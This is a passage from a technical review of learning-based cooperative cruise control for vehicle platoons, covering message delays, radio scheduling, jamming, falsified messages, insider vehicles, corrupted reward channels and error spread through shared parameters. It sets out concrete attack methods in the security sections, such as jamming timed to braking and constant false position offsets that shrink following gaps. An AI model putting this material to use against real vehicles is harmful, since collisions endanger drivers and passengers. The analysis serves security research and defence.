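| Random, one to five steps | Augmented | −4.10 | about 8,000 |

The followers that trained on random delays did worst, even though they had the augmented state. In this test, training on the right delays mattered at least as much as having the right state. Liu and colleagues point out that real delays persist from one step to the next, while their random delays were drawn independently at each step. Independent draws can also produce impossible sequences. A follower can always keep its latest message, so its information can age by at most one step at a time, but in random training the age could jump from one step to five.

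The comparison with the delayed observation probably overstates the benefit of the augmented state. Liu and colleagues pair the predecessor's old position and speed with the follower's own old position and speed so that both describe the same moment, although the follower has current measurements of its own position and speed. The list of past commands helps largely by restoring the information that this pairing discards. A simpler follower could combine the old message with its own current measurements, and would then need only the past commands that its engine or brakes had not yet carried out. Liu and colleagues did not include such a follower in the comparison. Their vehicles also have no radar and receive all their information about the predecessor by radio. A real follower with working radar would have nearly current measurements of the gap and speed difference, so a late message would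 affect it less.

The differences are large as percentages (46% and 52%) but small in distance. A gap error of 10 m lowers the reward by 1 at each step. If the totals are plain sums over the 120 steps of a run, the average gap error was at most about 4 cm for the best version and 9 cm for the worst. Liu and colleagues give no collision counts, and their evidence for string stability is a single test run in which the followers' oscillations shrank towards the back of the platoon. They also report one average per method, without the spread between training runs. That omission matters because one of Boin and colleagues' four runs failed badly on a similar task.

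The best version had an advantage because it was tested with the same delays it had trained on. The experiment therefore supports matching the two, but it doesn't show what happens when the radio link gets worse than anything in training, for example in a tunnel or near a jammer. The version with mismatched delays gives some indication, since it performed about half as well after training on delays in a range that its designers considered plausible.

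### Sending messages when they matter

If a delay is harmless while the predecessor drives steadily, it can leave the frequencies to other users at those times. Lei and colleagues built a radio controller that learns to do this. Every millisecond, each predecessor decides whether to transmit, on which frequencies and at what power. Transmitting gets its message to the follower sooner but interferes with other vehicles' uploads.

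To weigh one against the other, Lei and colleagues measure the harm of a delay in the follower's own reward. Let V*(x) be the total reward that a follower with current information can expect if it always chooses the best command. Let Q*(x, u) be its expected total if it first carries out u, the command that the real follower chose from its old information, and chooses perfectly afterwards. The difference,

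A(x, u) = Q*(x, u) − V*(x)

is zero when the delay made no difference to the value of the command, and negative otherwise. (This A is a number, called the advantage, and has nothing to do with the matrix above.) Lei and colleagues prove that these differences, added up over a run with the usual discount for later steps, equal the total loss caused by the delay. They make A part of the predecessor's reward for its radio decisions. They also put the predecessor's own recent commands into the state of its radio controller, which gives that controller the very information the follower lacks.

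They compared this with two other radio controllers. These were also designed for fast uploads, but their other goal was to minimise the delay or the age of messages, regardless of content. All three controlled the radio for followers that used the same driving policy.

| What the radio controller tries to limit | Upload rate | Total reward of four followers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3.66 Mbit/s | −1.42 |
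| Age of messages | 3.64 Mbit/s | −1.42 |
| Harm to control | 4.40 Mbit/s | −1.54 |
| Harm to control, without special replay | 4.75 Mbit/s | −28.19 |

Limiting harm raised the upload rate by about 20% and made following about 8% worse. In one run Lei and colleagues examined closely, messages arrived with the shortest possible delay when the predecessor's command was changing quickly, and with longer delays when it was nearly constant. They again report tracking and comfort but not collisions.

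The controller receives information about uploads every millisecond but about harm to the followers' control only every 50 ms, which makes the harm hard to learn from. Lei and colleagues therefore replay the experiences that contain it more often. The last row shows the controller trained without this extra replay, which learned to favour uploads so strongly that the followers' control collapsed. Its upload rate was still the best of the four, so a network operator who looked only at that rate would have chosen it.

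The driving policy in these tests had trained with randomly chosen frequencies, so its training delays did not match the delays it now faced. Training it further on the new delays improved its total slightly, from about −1.55 to −1.49. However, the new radio link was mostly better than the one it had trained with, and a mismatch may reduce performance far more when the new link is worse.

The result makes it harder for a vehicle that learns on the road to use link quality as a measure of trust, because two messages of the same age can differ greatly in usefulness. The sender has the best information about that difference.

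### Messages that vehicles learn to compose

*Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Jiang, Choi and Sun, 2024) uses "communication-aware" to mean that vehicles learn what to send each other. Its simulation contains no delay or packet loss.

Each follower measures its own speed and acceleration, its gap to the vehicle in front and the difference between their speeds. A neural network combines these measurements with a message from the vehicle behind and passes the result forwards. A second network combines that result with a message from the vehicle in front and passes its own output backwards, so information from each follower can reach all the others. The learned part of the controller adds a correction to the acceleration calculated by the Intelligent Driver Model, a conventional car-following formula.

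Jiang and colleagues counted how often time to collision fell below a threshold. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. This came closer to measuring safety than the 2023 work did, though they did not count collisions. In tests with ten followers using the learning method DDPG, the count below 1.5 s was 61 with learned messages and 117 without them. With TD3, a newer method, the counts were 55 and 100.

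These figures need some caution because a second table gives the count for DDPG without messages, also with ten followers, as 66 instead of 117, which would make the benefit small. In the same table, with 20 followers, the version with messages had more of these dangerous moments (113) than the version without (85), although it did better on the milder threshold of 4 s. Jiang and colleagues also tested a stop-and-go situation that was not in the training data. The version with messages had no moments below 1.5 s and the version without had one, which is too few to compare the two.

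The design would probably perform worse over a real radio link. Every 0.1 s, messages pass from the last follower to the first and back, each depending on the one before. With ten followers, that makes 18 transmissions in sequence, leaving less than 6 ms for each. If each vehicle instead sent one message every 0.1 s, as is common, information from the last follower would take almost a second to reach the first. A single lost message would also cut off all the information collected up to that point in the chain. Jiang and colleagues list sensor failures and other unexpected events as future work.

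### Choosing which vehicles to listen to

DCT-MARL, the 2025 system by Xu and colleagues, uses the delay-conditioned reward from the 2023 work and also addresses packet loss. A follower can receive messages from several vehicles and learns which to use.

The learning happens in simulation, where a central critic has information about the whole platoon. For each pair of vehicles, the critic calculates how much the first vehicle's choice of action would change if it took the second vehicle's action into account. If the change exceeds a threshold, the second vehicle counts as relevant. A small network then learns to predict this relevance from what the first vehicle can observe, so that the vehicle can later choose its partners without the critic. Another rule halves a sender's weight for each place it is further away. With messages from one, two and three places ahead, the weights are 57%,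 29% and 14%. If the nearest vehicle's message is lost, the other two get 67% and 33%.

Messages from vehicles further ahead can replace some of the lost information. If the third vehicle in a line brakes and its message reaches the fifth, the fifth has a warning even if it has received nothing from the fourth. But it still lacks information about how the fourth vehicle, which it might hit, has responded.

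Xu and colleagues use a smaller state than Liu and colleagues. It contains the follower's own current position, speed and acceleration, its last command and the delay. If the follower's measurements of itself were also delayed, one past command would not be enough to handle a long delay, but these measurements are current.

The researchers trained each method three times and compared DCT-MARL with four other methods on a platoon of six vehicles, behind a leader that followed recordings of congested motorway traffic. The tracking index in this table is an average of squared gap and speed errors, so lower is better. The comfort score is 1 for a vehicle whose acceleration never changes.

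| Method | How it deals with the radio link | Tracking index, first follower | Tracking index, fifth follower | Comfort, fifth follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC (no learning) | Weights messages by link quality | 0.109 | 0.312 | 0.302 |
| D³PG | Learns to adapt its partners to link quality | 0.097 | 0.221 | 0.548 |
| DEC-MARL | Compensates for delay, fixed partners | 0.114 | 0.279 | 0.505 |
| LEB-MARL | Learns its partners, ignores link quality | 0.103 | 0.221 | 0.629 |
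| DCT-MARL | Compensates for delay, learns its partners | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.775 |

The difference is small at the front of the platoon and large at the back. From the first follower to the fifth, the index more than doubles with DEC-MARL but rises by 20% with DCT-MARL. The comparison with DEC-MARL comes closest to isolating what the choice of partners adds to delay compensation, but DEC-MARL is a separate algorithm and may perform worse for other reasons.

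Xu and colleagues call the tracking index a measure of string stability, though it averages over whole runs and doesn't test each frequency. They also omit information that a safety engineer would want first. They don't state how long the delays were or what share of messages was lost, so readers can't tell how poor a radio link the system handled or whether it was tested beyond its training conditions. Nor do they say whether any collisions or violations of the minimum gap occurred, even though their reward heavily penalizes such violations.

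### Late and lost messages at intersections

More recent work on poor radio links does count collisions, but at intersections. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a junction without traffic lights, used by both automated and human-driven vehicles. The first automated vehicle in each lane repeatedly chooses between Stop and Go. When a message is late or lost, the receiving vehicle keeps its last valid record of the sender, so two vehicles may base their decisions on different information about the same traffic.

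A local rule can therefore override the learned policy. Each vehicle sends the others its intention with a timestamp, and the rule then compares the intentions and can change a Go to a Stop, much like a safety filter. In the main test, 97.53% of vehicles completed the crossing and 0.10% collided. Fan and colleagues report that the trained policy stayed robust over the tested ranges of delay and packet loss, but that safety margins narrowed when human drivers were unpredictable in several ways at once.

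This result doesn't apply directly to platoons. A vehicle at a stop line that has only old records can wait for new ones, but a follower travelling at 25 m/s with a time gap of half a second can't wait in the same way, and braking as a precaution disturbs all the vehicles behind it.

One detail that does carry over is Fan and colleagues' reward, which includes a bonus when a vehicle's Go stands and a penalty when the local rule changes it to Stop. Whether the rule changes a Go depends on which intention messages have arrived, so the same choice in the same traffic can earn a different reward when a message is missing. If such a vehicle kept learning after deployment, anyone able to block or forge an intention message could influence what it learned.

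## Jamming, false messages and manipulated rewards

Congestion and obstacles delay or destroy messages regardless of their content. An attacker can choose which messages go missing and when, and can also send false ones. A fault that always comes at the worst moment, or always pushes a value in the same direction, can do much more harm than a random fault of the same size.

### What an attacker can touch

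van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, assume that the attacker has gained control of a follower. This vehicle is a legitimate member of the platoon, holds valid cryptographic keys and sends correctly formatted messages. They exclude the leader because whoever controls it already controls the whole platoon. The attacker's main aim is to cause a crash, or failing that, to make the platoon unstable.

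The controllers in their study do not learn. In a platoon that learns, the reward becomes a further target, and an attack can harm both how a vehicle drives now and what it learns:

| What the attacker changes | Driving now | What the vehicle learns | Would link quality reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether messages arrive | Worse | Worse if the state or reward uses messages | Yes, but not that the cause is an attack |
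| What messages contain | Worse if the controller uses the false value | Worse if the state or reward uses it | No, false messages can arrive on time |
| The reward | Unchanged at first | Worse, and later driving with it | Only if the attacker blocks reward messages |
| How a vehicle in the platoon drives | Worse for the vehicles behind | Worse, though every measurement is correct | No |

A vehicle that judged its data only by link quality would therefore miss most of these attacks. It could miss even jamming if it measured only signal strength, because jamming adds interference but leaves the wanted signal as strong as before. Van der Heijden and colleagues also count overloading the hardware that checks message signatures as jamming. The radio link then works perfectly, but the vehicle can't verify messages in time to use them. The age of the newest verified message would reveal both problems.

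Research on attacks against learning systems usually separates training from deployment. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attacks on trained policies, partly because an attacker can't always interfere with training. But an attacker can interfere with the training of a vehicle that learns on the road, because it trains within radio range of strangers.

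### Jamming

*Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and Zeng, 2017) simulates a lead vehicle and ten followers. Each follower uses radar to measure its distance from the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. The vehicle ahead also transmits its commanded acceleration to the follower every 100 ms. Whether a message arrives depends on the distance between the two vehicles, interference from a jammer flying above the platoon, and fading, the random variation in signal strength caused by copies of a signal reaching the receiver by different paths.

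The platoon is string stable down to a time gap of 0.284 s if every message arrives, and down to 2.101 s under ACC, which uses no messages. The worked example near the start of this report used the same two controller constants (0.25 and 0.5) but had an ACC minimum of 1.46 s. The minimum is higher here because the controller responds to changes in the gap error, which depend on the follower's own acceleration as well as the speed difference.

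Alipour-Fanid and colleagues tested jamming at a time gap of 1 s, at which the platoon needs messages for string stability. They ran 1,000 patterns of leader driving 10,000 times each and averaged the largest gap error of each follower. With the jammer above the first follower, these errors no longer shrank steadily towards the back. The effect weakened as the jammer moved back, and the platoon was stable again when the jammer reached the fourth vehicle. Errors that arise nearer the front affect more vehicles because they pass through every vehicle behind.

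A platoon may keep some of the benefit of radio communication when jamming is only partial. Van der Heijden and colleagues report that an earlier study by the same group found CACC to be string stable at a time gap of 1.7 s under partial jamming, compared with 2.2 s for ACC.

When jammed, a follower in the 2017 design keeps acting on the last acceleration it received instead of switching to ACC. If that value was +1 m/s² and the vehicle ahead then starts to brake, the radio part of the controller still commands 1 m/s² of acceleration, which the radar part has to cancel. With the constants above, cancelling it takes a gap error of 4 m at equal, steady speeds, or a closing speed of 2 m/s at the right gap. Until then, the follower is worse off than if it had ignored the radio.

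Jamming is most dangerous when the leader brakes. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues simulated the gap between the leader and the first follower 10,000 times for one driving pattern. With fading alone, the follower kept a safe distance. The gap fell to zero in some runs with constant jamming, and also in some runs where the jammer was active only while the leader was slowing down. They do not report the share of runs that ended this way. Average packet loss is still a poor measure of danger, since jamming for part of the journey was enough to cause crashes.

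In the model, link quality also depends on how the vehicles drive. Doubling the distance between two vehicles cuts the received signal to a quarter, while the jammer above them may be as close as before. A follower that widens its gap because messages are missing therefore makes further losses more likely, and the vehicles need more transmission power to stay string stable under jamming. A learner's own policy thus partly determines its link quality.

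### Three controllers without messages

van der Heijden and colleagues compared three controllers in simulated platoons of eight vehicles:

- The fixed-distance controller keeps the same gap at every speed, between 5 and 20 m in these tests. It uses the measured distance and the speeds and accelerations that the leader and the predecessor report.
- The loss-tolerant controller keeps a time gap and estimates the predecessor's acceleration when messages stop.
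- The consensus controller uses the reported position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle in the platoon, and also responds to vehicles behind.

The leader's speed rose and fell every five seconds. All messages stopped permanently at one of six moments while the leader was accelerating. This represents the worst possible jamming, so it may overstate what a real jammer could do.

The fixed-distance controller did worst. Vehicles crashed at all six distances when jamming began in the middle of the acceleration phase, at relative speeds of up to about 4.3 m/s (15 km/h), but none crashed when it began at the end of the phase. The likely reason is again an outdated acceleration value, which does the most harm when it is high. Jamming could cause a crash during at least two seconds of each five-second cycle.

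A longer distance did not always help. In one test, the collision speed was 3.6 m/s at 20 m, compared with 1.8 m/s at 13 m. At 13 m, the fourth vehicle hit the attacker's vehicle in front of it. At 20 m, the fourth vehicle avoided this crash, but the fifth then ran into it. The simulation recorded only the first collision in each run, so the number of any further collisions is unknown.

With the loss-tolerant controller, vehicles crashed only at an average speed of 50 km/h, with an impact speed of just 0.64 m/s. With the consensus controller, they crashed only when jamming began at the end of the acceleration phase, at average speeds of 50 and 80 km/h. In the consensus controller's other tests, gaps differed from their targets by as much as 86 m, so the vehicles hardly formed a platoon any more. Van der Heijden and colleagues found crashes with these two controllers only at the lower speeds,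 where both keep shorter gaps, yet they write that jamming works better against both at higher speeds.

Jamming could impair a vehicle that is still learning even after the jamming stops. Suppose a follower calculates its reward correctly from radar but has the predecessor's reported acceleration in its state. During jamming, this value stops changing, and the critic learns that it is a poor predictor of what will happen next. If the state does not include the age of the message, the follower may continue to discount the value once the radio works again and respond too weakly to a real warning of braking. This is an inference from how critics learn, and neither 2017 study tested it.

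### False values in valid messages

van der Heijden and colleagues also let the third vehicle in the platoon send false data. In separate tests, it reported a position that drifted away from the true one, a constant false speed, or a constant false acceleration of up to 30 m/s² in either direction.

| False value | Fixed distance | Loss-tolerant | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No crash | No crash | Crashes at 2 to 9 m/s |
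| Speed | Crashes | No crash | No crash |
| Acceleration | Crashes | Crashes | No crash |

The data each controller uses mostly explains the pattern. Only the consensus controller uses reported positions, so false positions caused crashes only with that controller. It tolerated false accelerations, probably because it combines data from all the vehicles, which gives a single false value less weight.

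Falsely reporting strong acceleration is much more dangerous than falsely reporting braking. A vehicle that falsely reports strong acceleration makes its follower speed up and crash. If it falsely reports braking, the follower drops back until its distance sensor detects that the gap is too large and the controller switches to ACC. An attacker can thus break up a platoon without causing a crash, which wastes fuel and road space.

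Van der Heijden and colleagues chose extreme false values, such as an acceleration of 30 m/s², to find the largest possible effect. No car accelerates that fast, and they point out that simple plausibility checks would detect most of their attacks. But a small false value that passes every check can still shift what a reinforcement learner learns if it stays constant for long enough.

In the earlier example, a follower learned from old positions to keep too large a gap. An attacker can instead make the gap too small. If the vehicle ahead always reports a position 5 m ahead of its true one, a follower at 25 m/s that calculates its gap from reported positions will earn its highest reward at a true gap of 22 m instead of 27 m, as if the designer had chosen a time gap of 0.8 s. The messages are fresh, the signal is strong and every reported value is plausible. A follower with radar could detect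 a false position from the vehicle directly ahead, but not from one two places ahead that its radar can't reach.

### What message authentication prevents

Security standards for vehicle radio, such as IEEE 1609.2, require a digital signature on each message. The sender signs with a secret key, and a certificate shows receivers that the key belongs to a legitimate vehicle. The certificates use pseudonyms so that others cannot easily track a driver.

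According to van der Heijden and colleagues, these measures stop several attacks if vehicles implement them correctly. An outsider without a valid key can't pose as a member of the platoon. Nobody can alter another vehicle's message unnoticed, because the signature would no longer match. Synchronised clocks let receivers reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and resent.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that its content is true. A platoon member can sign a false speed report with a valid key, and the message will pass every cryptographic check. An attacker who can use several certificates at once can also make one vehicle pose as several, which is called a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent jamming either, and the time needed to verify them can itself cause messages to be lost. They also don't protect a vehicle's own sensors. If an attacker manipulates the readings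 of a camera or lidar, a reward calculated from them will be wrong even if every message is genuine.

Authentication narrows the problem to jammers, sensor attacks and insiders. A signature ties each message to a certificate, so the authorities can revoke an insider's certificate once someone detects a false message. If a vehicle learns on the road, revocation only stops further false data. Its policy and stored experiences still contain the effects of the old messages, unless it has recorded which sender each experience depended on and can remove those effects.

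### An insider that changes its behaviour

An insider can also do harm without sending a single false message, simply by driving badly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning*, give the example of a driver who slows to let another vehicle merge and then speeds up to hit it, so that the other driver appears to be at fault and the insurance pays. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who developed DCT-MARL.)

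The model has two players, a decision maker and an insider. In one of the road examples, they are a leading and a following vehicle that are meant to keep a safe distance and a preferred speed. The insider secretly minimises a different cost function, which combines a private goal with a penalty for departing from cooperative behaviour. A high penalty makes the insider cautious and hard to detect, while a low one makes it openly aggressive. The insider can also switch between cooperative, selfish and hostile behaviour at times the decision maker doesn't know.

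The decision maker faces a non-stationary learning problem because each switch changes how the road responds to its actions. A follower whose predecessor is still learning faces a similar problem.

Xu, Chen and colleagues respond to this by having the decision maker update its controller repeatedly. The decision maker drives with its current controller, adds small test signals to its commands and records what happens. It then calculates an improved controller from this batch of data, and repeats the calculation on the same batch until the result settles. The learning is "off-policy" because the data come from a different controller than the one being improved, so the vehicle doesn't need to try out each intermediate version on the road. It drives with the new controller for a fixed interval before learning again.

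They prove that this works if the interval ΔT between learning phases is short enough:

ΔT < ω − ln(2ν)/γ − 2ζ

Here ω is the shortest time for which the insider keeps to one behaviour, and ζ is the longest time the decision maker needs to collect a batch of data. The rate γ describes how quickly the system settles under the right controller, and ν, which is at least 1, measures how much the cost of the same deviation can differ between behaviours. The term 2ζ allows for two learning phases because the insider may switch during one, mixing data from two behaviours, and the next phase then provides data from a single behaviour.

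Suppose the insider keeps to each behaviour for at least 30 s, a batch takes 5 s, γ is 0.2 per second and ν is 2. The interval must then be shorter than 30 − 6.9 − 10 = 13.1 s. If the insider can switch every 15 s, this limit is negative and no interval satisfies the condition. The guarantee thus depends on how long the insider chooses to keep to each behaviour, and an insider that knew how long learning took could switch too fast for the guarantee to hold.

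When the condition holds, the distance between the actual state and the desired one shrinks exponentially to within a constant. This constant can be larger than the gap between the vehicles, so the theorem does not rule out a collision. The theorem also assumes linear dynamics, limited differences between successive behaviours, a stable initial controller, and full observation of the state, which a follower that depends on late messages would not have. The model has only two players, so it does not show how the test signals would affect a line of vehicles behind.

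Even so, the result weakens the case for learning less when data are suspect. A vehicle with a frozen policy would continue to assume cooperation from an insider whose behaviour had changed. The scheme relies on regular learning, so an attacker that could interrupt that learning by jamming would weaken the defence.

### When any reward may be false

The decision maker in that model can trust its own cost function. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study what a learner can achieve when it can't trust the reward it receives. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the learner observes. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the learner collects than it would have if it had known the true rewards from the start.

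Their starting point is an impossibility result. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every learner is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image that produces exactly the same observations. Take a follower that can choose between two gaps:

| Gap | Observed reward | True reward if the channel is honest | True reward if the channel reverses every score |
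|---|---|---|---|
| 27 m | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 m | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both worlds produce the same data, so the follower cannot learn which column is true, however much data it collects. Choosing 27 m gives a regret of zero in the honest world and 0.7 in the reversed one, and choosing 10 m swaps these values. Choosing each gap half the time gives a regret of 0.35 in both worlds, and no strategy can guarantee less.

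An engineer would reject the reversed world because they know that 10 m is too close at motorway speed, but that knowledge doesn't come from the reward. The theorem shows that a learner needs an assumption of this kind about how its rewards can go wrong, and that it cannot get one from the rewards themselves.

Reinforcement learning can fail even when the number of false rewards is limited. Everitt and colleagues describe an easy environment where the learner can move freely between states, stay in any of them and find high rewards in many. Even if only two states have false rewards, a standard learner can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 20 such states, this is 0.95 out of a possible 1. The learner settles in the state with the highest observed reward, which may be one of the two with false rewards. A learner that allows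 for corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do equally badly. Both learners observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they have no other evidence to contradict an inflated reward.

### Checking a reward from elsewhere

Learning becomes possible when the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can then learn all the true rewards if each state's reward can be observed either from a state where observations are known to be correct, or from more than 2q states, of which at most q give false observations. In the second case, the false observations are always in the minority, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

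A company that retrains centrally could use the depot as the safe place, provided that the attacker hasn't also altered the vehicles' logs, but a vehicle that learns while driving has no such place.

The majority vote would apply if several vehicles reported on the same event. This goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues count false places of observation, not false witnesses. If up to two members of a platoon may lie, five reports are enough. But if an attacker jams two of the three honest reports, the two false ones outnumber the one that is left. A vehicle that uses several certificates could also outvote the honest reports by adding false ones. The vote is therefore safe only if the follower knows how many reports to expect and does not decide when too many are missing. A measure of link quality is useful even against false content, because it shows how many honest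 reports may be missing.

The theorem also assumes that the learner can visit every state as often as necessary, which a vehicle can't do if some states are crashes. The proof doesn't provide a practical method either. With 100 states, five actions and an average of at most ten steps between any two states, its upper limit on the learning time exceeds 10²¹ steps.

If no independent check is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard. Their learner explores all the states, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. An inflated state can still be chosen, but it no longer wins automatically. In the easy environment described above, the average regret is at most

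1 − (1 − √p)²

where p is the share of states with false rewards. For p = 0.1%, the limit is about 0.06. It rises to 0.19 for 1% and 0.53 for 10%. The method suits a fault that affects a few unusual states, such as a bridge that confuses the radar. It offers little against an attacker who shifts every reward that depends on messages, since p would then be close to 1.

### Attacks on several learners at once

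These theorems concern a single learner. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies several agents that learn at the same time, with an attacker between them and their environment. The attacker can change a reward before an agent receives it, or replace an action before it takes effect. The attacker aims to make the agents adopt a policy of its choice.

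Liu and Lai call an attack successful if the number of steps on which the learners depart from this policy grows more slowly than the total number of steps, and efficient if the total amount of manipulation does too. If both grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, an attacker would have to interfere about 1,000 times in the first million steps but only about 10,000 times in the first hundred million. The share of affected steps would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, so the attack would become harder to detect with a monitor that looks for a high rate of anomalies.

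Liu and Lai show that in some environments, an attacker who changes only rewards or only actions cannot succeed efficiently, even with complete knowledge of the environment. They also give conditions under which each attack works on its own. An attacker who changes both rewards and actions can efficiently attack any learners whose average regret would shrink towards zero over time, because such learners adapt reliably to whatever rewards they receive. This attacker initially needs no knowledge of the environment or the learning method.

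To replace an action in a platoon, an attacker would have to take over a vehicle's driving computer or its connection to the brakes. An attacker with only a radio can't do this, and can change a reward only if the vehicle calculates it from messages or receives it in a message. A reward calculated locally from radar can't be changed this way. Liu and Lai's limits on reward-only attacks are for learners that always observe the true state of their environment. They don't carry over to a follower that gets both its state and its reward by radio, because a false message can change both together.

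## How one vehicle's wrong update affects the others

A wrong policy update in one vehicle can affect the others in two ways. It changes how that vehicle drives, and the vehicles behind have to react to this behaviour and learn from it. If the vehicles share policy parameters, the error also passes directly into the other vehicles' policies. These two effects spread at different speeds and in different directions, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

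### Errors that travel through driving

If each vehicle responds only to vehicles ahead, one vehicle's bad driving affects only the vehicles behind it. Eight vehicles that each enlarge an oscillation by 10% make it 1.1⁸ = 2.14 times its original size. But a bad update to one vehicle changes only one of these eight factors.

In the earlier example with a time gap of half a second, a follower that ignores its predecessor's reported acceleration enlarges the worst oscillation by 21%. Suppose a bad update causes one follower to do this, while the followers behind it still use the messages. Each of them shrinks an oscillation of that frequency by about 10%, so it is 1.21 times its original size at the faulty vehicle, 1.09 times at the next and 0.98 times at the one after. If five followers in a row had learned the same mistake, the oscillation would grow to about 2.6 times its original size. Vehicles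 that still use the messages can therefore damp the oscillation caused by one faulty vehicle ahead, provided that the first one or two have enough room. Parameter sharing is dangerous largely because it can put the same mistake into every vehicle.

The vehicles behind may also learn behaviour that later becomes inappropriate. If a vehicle brakes late and hard, its follower is right to brake at the slightest sign of trouble. After engineers repair the vehicle ahead, the follower still brakes this early when it no longer needs to, and training on its stored experiences continues to reinforce the habit.

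In the five-vehicle platoons that Boin and colleagues trained, the fourth and fifth vehicles took longer to settle than the first three. But these were normal training runs, and nobody introduced a wrong update in one vehicle to measure how it affected what the vehicles behind it learned.

### Errors that travel through shared parameters

In federated learning, vehicles send a server their learned weights or gradients instead of their driving records. The server averages these updates and sends the result back. Vehicles can also exchange updates directly with their neighbours and average them. In either case, an error in one vehicle's update becomes part of the average.

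A simple model shows how far the error gets. Let xᵢ(k) be the error in one parameter of vehicle i after k rounds of averaging. The first vehicle keeps an error e and takes in nothing from the others. Every other vehicle starts without error and, in each round, averages equally with its predecessor:

xᵢ(k+1) = ½·xᵢ(k) + ½·xᵢ₋₁(k)

The second vehicle closes half of its remaining distance to e in every round, so

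x₂(k) = e·(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

Putting this into the equation for the third vehicle gives

x₃(k) = e·(1 − (k+1)·2⁻ᵏ).

The third vehicle has no error after one round, because its predecessor had none to pass on yet, and e/4 after two. In general, a vehicle j places behind the first holds a share of e equal to the probability of at least j heads in k tosses of a fair coin. The table shows these shares:

| Rounds of averaging | Second vehicle | Third vehicle | Fifth vehicle |
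|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 97% | 81% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 83% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The error e takes about two rounds to spread from one vehicle to the next, but every vehicle eventually has all of it, however long the platoon is.

This depends on the first vehicle keeping its error. If it corrects an error e after one round, the error peaks at e/2 in the second vehicle and e/4 in the third and then dies away, so a brief error can do less harm than a smaller one that is never corrected.

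So far, the followers have learned nothing of their own. Now suppose that in each round, a follower's own experience removes a fraction c of its error after averaging:

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − c)·[½·xᵢ(k) + ½·xᵢ₋₁(k)]

Setting xᵢ(k+1) equal to xᵢ(k) gives the level at which the error settles:

xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁·(1 − c)/(1 + c)

The error now shrinks from each vehicle to the next. With c = 0.1, each vehicle's error is 82% of its predecessor's, and the fifth vehicle's error is 45% of e. The fifth vehicle's error falls to about 1% of e with c = 0.5, but is 92% of e with c = 0.01. Local learning must be strong compared with the averaging to protect a vehicle.

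Local learning must also lead each vehicle towards the right value. If the same radio fault corrupts every follower's reward in the same way, their own experience leads them all towards the same wrong value. Vehicles far enough back end up close to that value even if the first vehicle has no error. Averaging doesn't reduce this shared error, though it can reduce independent ones.

The model represents a policy as a set of separate numbers. But two neural networks can store the same driving rule in different hidden units, so when vehicles share and average their parameters, the resulting network can drive badly even if each original drives well. The risk is greater when the vehicles have trained apart for a long time.

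### What sharing did in simulated platoons

Averaging also spreads what vehicles have learned correctly, which is why researchers propose it. Boin and colleagues tested sharing parameters among vehicles within a platoon and, separately, between vehicles in the same position in two platoons. Within a platoon, vehicles used parameters only from those ahead of them, so the first learning vehicle received none from those behind it.

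Each platoon had two learning vehicles. The server averaged either weights or gradients, which are the changes to the weights calculated from each vehicle's latest data. The table shows the average total reward per vehicle in a 60-second test, over four random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Who shared | No sharing | Shared gradients | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles within one platoon | −3.44 (0.24) | −4.53 (2.10) | −2.65 (0.07) |
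| Vehicles in the same position in two platoons | −3.67 (0.66) | −2.85 (0.11) | −2.84 (0.12) |

Sharing weights helped in both arrangements. Sharing gradients within a platoon gave inconsistent results across four runs, which scored −2.85, −8.05, −4.23 and −2.99. Two of them scored better than every run without sharing, and the other two scored worse than all of those runs.

A likely reason is that a gradient describes how to improve one policy in one kind of traffic. The first learning vehicle follows the leader, while the second follows a vehicle that is still learning, so a change that helps the first may harm the second. Vehicles in the same position in different platoons face similar traffic, and sharing gradients between them worked well. But the two arrangements also differed in how often vehicles shared gradients and when they stopped, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

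Boin and colleagues then tested shared weights in longer platoons, again with four seeds each:

| Learning vehicles | No sharing | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.55 | −3.54 |
| 4 | −35.02 | −3.73 |
| 5 | −5.93 | −4.08 |

The four runs without weight sharing averaged −35.02, mostly because of the failed run mentioned earlier, which scored −123.58. The other three averaged −5.50. The seed that failed scored −3.67 with shared weights. With three vehicles, sharing made practically no difference, although Boin and colleagues claim large advantages for platoons of up to five.

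The vehicles shared weights from the start of training, so sharing is better described as preventing the failure. They write that it corrected the failed run entirely, but the experiment doesn't show that sharing can correct policies that have already gone wrong. Across all these tests, one of 20 runs without shared weights failed this badly and none of the 20 with shared weights did, which is too few runs to say how often sharing prevents such a failure.

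These runs had no attacker, all parameters arrived intact, and the server averaged them synchronously. Boin and colleagues leave communication delay to future work. Their settings would also need a fast radio link. They list an interval of 0.1 s for averaging weights within a platoon, and a vehicle's policy and critic together have roughly 75,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, sending them ten times a second takes about 24 Mbit/s per vehicle, some five times the best upload rate in Lei and colleagues' radio simulation.

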